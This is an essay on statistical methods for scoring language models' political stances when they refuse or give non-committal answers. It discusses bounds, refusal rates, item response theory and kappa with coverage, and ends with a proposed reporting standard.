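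On a scale where zero is the midpoint, counting non-committal answers as zero treats "I won't say" as a position halfway between the sides. Timoneda describes three systems that could all average 5 on a scale of abortion views from 0 to 10. One refuses every question, one always gives a balanced answer, and one gives liberal answers to liberals and conservative answers to conservatives. Only the second holds the position the average describes. When he compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3, the average stayed flat, although Grok 4.3 had stopped accommodating liberal users on abortion but still accommodated conservative ones.

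Counting non-committal answers as a separate category avoids these assumptions. Bruinsma and colleagues did this for refusals, and *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists refusal rates beside its even-handedness scores. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90% or 91% on even-handedness but refused 1%, 3% and 8% of requests, respectively. However, two or three numbers don't produce a single ranking, which is probably why many researchers prefer an average.

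### Bounds in plain algebra

If nothing is known about *s*, it can be anything from 0 to 1. In the example, agreement is lowest when all 60 "don't know" answers become "disagree", which leaves the 30% who already agreed. It is highest when all 60 become "agree", which gives 90%:

lowest agreement = share agreeing

highest agreement = share agreeing + share non-committal

The gap between the bounds always equals the non-committal share. For an average on a longer scale, *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) gives the gap as the length of the scale times the share of answers missing. A five-point scale, from 1 to 5, is four points long, so if 60% of answers are missing, the average could lie anywhere within a 2.4-point range.

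More data won't narrow this range. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) stresses that the problem is distinct from sampling error. With 10,000 answers in the same proportions, a researcher would know the 30% and 90% bounds very precisely but still not know where between them the forced result would fall.

Even a small share of non-committal answers can matter in a close contest. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017) uses an illustrative poll in which 425 people choose Trump, 475 choose Clinton and 100 don't respond. Dropping the 100 non-respondents puts Trump at 47.2%. If all of them were hidden Trump voters, he would have 52.5% and win.

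Comparing models is even harder, because each model's agreement rate is known only within a range. Suppose a second model agrees 50 times, disagrees 45 times and says "don't know" 5 times, so its agreement rate is between 50% and 55%. The first model scores higher whether the researcher drops the "don't know" answers (75% versus 53%) or counts them as zero (+0.20 versus +0.05). But its agreement rate could be anywhere from 25 percentage points below the second model's to 40 points above it.

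*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts that the statistician William Cochran tried such bounds on surveys with missing answers in 1953 and gave them up because they were often so wide. Wide bounds are a real drawback if the aim is to rank models. But when 60% of the answers take no side, a narrow range requires an assumption, and readers should be able to see what it is.

*Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) separates missing answers by cause, using a study of HIV in Malawi. Some test results were missing because of careless data collection, which presumably had nothing to do with whether the person had HIV. Treating only those results as missing at random is easier to defend than treating all missing results that way, and it still narrows the bounds. If 20 of the 60 "don't know" answers had instead been blank replies from a broken connection, a researcher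 could drop those 20 and keep the other 40 as unknown, which would give bounds of 37.5% to 87.5%. The researcher would first have to check that the blanks were technical failures, since a content filter that blocks certain answers can also produce an empty reply.

The text of the replies can also narrow the bounds. If the model explained its "don't know" answers and gave reasons for disagreeing in 12 of the 60 explanations, counting those 12 as "disagree" would lower the upper bound from 90% to 78%. A researcher might also assume that the undecided answers lean toward agreement no more than the committed ones do. This assumption caps both *s* and overall agreement at 75%, and the forced answers in the example are consistent with it. Assuming that at least half of the undecided answers would agree raises the lower bound to 60%, but the forced result of 55% doesn't support that assumption.

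### A survey with a known outcome

Researchers can rarely check such assumptions, but a poll in Slovenia came close to allowing it. In the month before the country voted on independence from Yugoslavia, pollsters asked people whether they favoured independence and whether they would vote. The authorities had decided to treat staying at home as a "no". Verbeke, Molenberghs and Beunckens (2008), in *Formal and Informal Model Selection with Incomplete Data*, compare several ways of handling the "don't know" answers:

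| Method | Share who would turn out and vote "yes" |
|---|---|
| Drop everyone with a "don't know" | 92.8% |
| Bounds | 69.4% to 90.5% |
| Fill in from people who gave similar answers | 89.2% |
| Let "don't know" depend on the hidden answer | 78.2% |
| Actual vote | 88.5% |

Dropping respondents who answered "don't know" gave a figure above the upper bound because it discarded known "no" votes along with votes that were unknown. People who said they would stay at home counted as "no" even if they answered "don't know" on independence.

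Filling in the answers gave the estimate closest to the vote, and the researchers who first analysed the poll took this as support for the method. *Itemwise conditionally independent nonresponse modeling for incomplete multivariate data* (2016) does not use the vote to judge which assumption was best. This seems wise, since people can change their minds in a month. The poll alone couldn't show which assumption was best either, because Verbeke and colleagues list four statistical models that fit its answers equally well but put the "yes" share at values from 74.1% to 86.7%.

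A language model never has to cast a vote that would reveal its answer, so the bounds only give the range of possible scores if every answer took a side. They don't show that the model holds a position within that range.

### Refusals in the POBs survey

In *Think Again!*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) score refusals in two ways. Their survey of preferences, opinions and beliefs (POBs) covers 20 topics, and they asked each of ten models every question five times. On topics with two opposing sides, the answers run from −1 to +1, with "Neutral" at 0 and "Refused" as a separate option.

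One of their measures is reliability, which is how similar a model's five answers to the same question are. For this they place refusals off the scale altogether, half a point to the side of "Neutral". (They use an imaginary number, 0.5*i*, but it works like a point on a map.) A refusal is then equally far from strong agreement and strong disagreement:

reliability = 1 − average distance between pairs of answers ÷ 2

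A model that answers "Neutral" once and refuses once has a distance of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.75. If both answers were scored as zero, its reliability would be a perfect 1.

Kour and colleagues' *non-neutrality index* averages the strength of a model's answers and ignores their direction. Strong agreement and strong disagreement each count as 1, while neutral answers and refusals count as 0. A model that always refuses therefore scores 0, and it also gets the maximum reliability score. This suits their purpose, which is to help businesses find models that seldom express opinions to customers, but it doesn't show whether a model leans to one side when it does answer.

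The results on abortion show how far apart the two can be. Negative scores are pro-choice. The first two columns of figures come from the published results, and the last two are calculated from them:

| Model | Share of replies scored | Average of those replies | Average with the rest as zero | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9% | −1.00 | −0.09 | −1.00 to +0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 24% | −0.88 | −0.21 | −0.97 to +0.55 |
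| Mistral Large | 37% | −0.89 | −0.33 | −0.96 to +0.30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 90% | −0.19 | −0.17 | −0.27 to −0.07 |

GPT-4 Turbo is the most pro-choice of the ten models if the researcher drops refusals, and the least pro-choice if the researcher scores them as zero. Llama always answered, so its score is the same under every scoring rule.

Counting refusals as zero also makes changes in the index hard to interpret, because the index can rise when a model's answers get stronger or when it refuses less often. GPT-4 Turbo's index rose from 0.43 to 0.57 when it was prompted to reason before answering, but Kour and colleagues report that the GPT models also refused much less often when they reasoned. In the published breakdown, GPT-4 Turbo refused about 40% of the time, averaged over the 20 topics. If its other answers had an average strength of 0.72,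 its index would be 0.43, and a drop in refusals to 21% would raise it to 0.57 without any answer becoming stronger. Reporting the average strength of the non-refusal answers beside the refusal rate would separate the two explanations.

### Modelling the decision to answer

*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* measures whether a model answers separately from which way it leans. The researchers collected free-text replies from six models to 105 statements about American politics, such as "Abortion should be illegal". Two were ordinary versions of ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B, and the other four were copies the researchers had trained to be liberal or conservative. Another model labeled each reply with one of four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

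The first stage uses *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the questions together. Here the "ability" is a tendency to avoid answering:

probability of avoiding = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*α*(*θ* − *β*)))

*θ* is the model's tendency to avoid statements, *β* is the value of *θ* at which a model would avoid this statement half the time, and *α* is how sharply the statement separates models by that tendency. A model whose *θ* is one point above *β* avoids the statement 73% of the time if *α* is 1 and 88% of the time if *α* is 2. A second stage then estimates the model's left–right lean using only the replies that don't avoid the statement.

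ChatGPT avoided 92.6% of the statements and the ordinary Llama 55.0%. The politically trained copies avoided between 0.4% and 12.6%. The researchers conclude that ordinary models are less biased than earlier studies claimed. This fairly describes what a user of ChatGPT 3.5 would have seen, but it is not evidence that the model had no political leaning.

The method improves on simply dropping non-committal answers because it accounts for which statements a model answered, so a model that answers only the mild ones doesn't automatically look moderate. It still doesn't show which side a model would have taken when it avoided answering, and for ChatGPT the second stage uses about 820 of roughly 11,000 replies.

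The researchers also chose not to score avoided replies as a midpoint. They cite research on people in which a middle category improved measurement on topics where many respondents were truly neutral and worsened it on polarising ones. Their argument against treating a refusal as a middling opinion is convincing, but it leaves no separate category for a reply that weighs both sides and settles in the middle. If the sorting model labels such a reply "prefer not to answer", a balanced view again becomes indistinguishable from a refusal.

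### Agreement and coverage

Researchers face the same choice when they test whether a model's answers survive a change of wording. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked 43 models to pretend to be American voters and answer 92 survey questions, then repeated the questions in other wordings. They measured agreement between two sets of answers with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the matches expected by chance:

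kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Answers that match 90% of the time when chance alone would give 50% have a kappa of 0.8. The researchers calculated kappa once with refusals and other replies as a third category, and once using only the questions on which the model took a side both times. They also report *coverage*, the share of questions left in the second calculation. Here are some results for the wording that dropped the pretence of being a voter:

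| Model | Kappa with refusals | Kappa without refusals | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.87 | 98% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.64 | 0.61 | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.49 | 0.87 | 76% |
| Phi 4 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.05 | 1.00 | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.01 | 1.00 | 2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's perfect consistency score of 1.00 is based on only two questions, which readers could not tell without the coverage column. When the reworded prompt still had the model pretend to be a voter, its coverage was 87% and it was much less consistent, with a kappa of 0.38 excluding refusals.

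Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that the role-play doesn't produce their results, and give an average kappa of about 0.7 without it. That average covers the 33 models that took a side on at least half of the questions in every wording, which include no Gemini models. The average over all models with a score is 0.62. The role clearly mattered for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took sides on most questions as a voter and on almost none as itself. The conclusion holds for models that answer with or without the role, and readers can find the exception in the published coverage figures.

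### A short reporting standard

A published claim about a model's stance should include:

- the question, the full list of answers and the details of any force applied
- the count of each kind of reply, with midpoints, "don't know", refusals and unusable replies listed separately
- the commitment rate, next to every stance score
- the score among committed answers, and the bounds over all answers
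- the number of different questions that the committed answers come from, and the churn floor
- how often the model takes the same non-committal option on questions with a clear answer

GPT-4 Turbo's result on abortion is a good test because its average of −1.00 is at the pro-choice end of the POBs scale. Kour and colleagues asked 20 questions on the topic five times each, for a total of 100 replies. All the replies were in the right format, so the 9% that were scored were nine answers and the other 91 replies were refusals. All nine answers must have scored −1.00, so none was "Neutral" and the commitment rate is also 9%. Scoring every refusal as −1 gives a lower bound of −1.00, and scoring every refusal as +1 gives an upper bound of +0.82.

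The prompt instructed the model to pick the answer that best matched its opinion, or the refusal option if it refused to answer. It also included two sample answers, one in favor of slightly higher taxes on high incomes and one of "No opinion" on banning social media for minors. Either sample could have influenced the replies.

The model answered each question only five times, so the nine answers must come from at least two questions, and they may not come from many more. Even if all nine were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the pro-choice share of such answers would extend down to about 66%. A breakdown by question would show whether the model took a side on abortion in general or only on a couple of particular statements.

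The survey has no questions with a clear answer, but its other topics partly test for option capture. Even with the same refusal option listed, GPT-4 Turbo answered 99% of the questions about competition and cooperation, so a rule about sensitive topics explains its refusals elsewhere better than the mere presence of the option does.

Adding these details changes "GPT-4 Turbo is strongly pro-choice" to "In 100 replies to 20 questions about abortion, GPT-4 Turbo refused 91 times and gave strongly pro-choice answers the other nine times".
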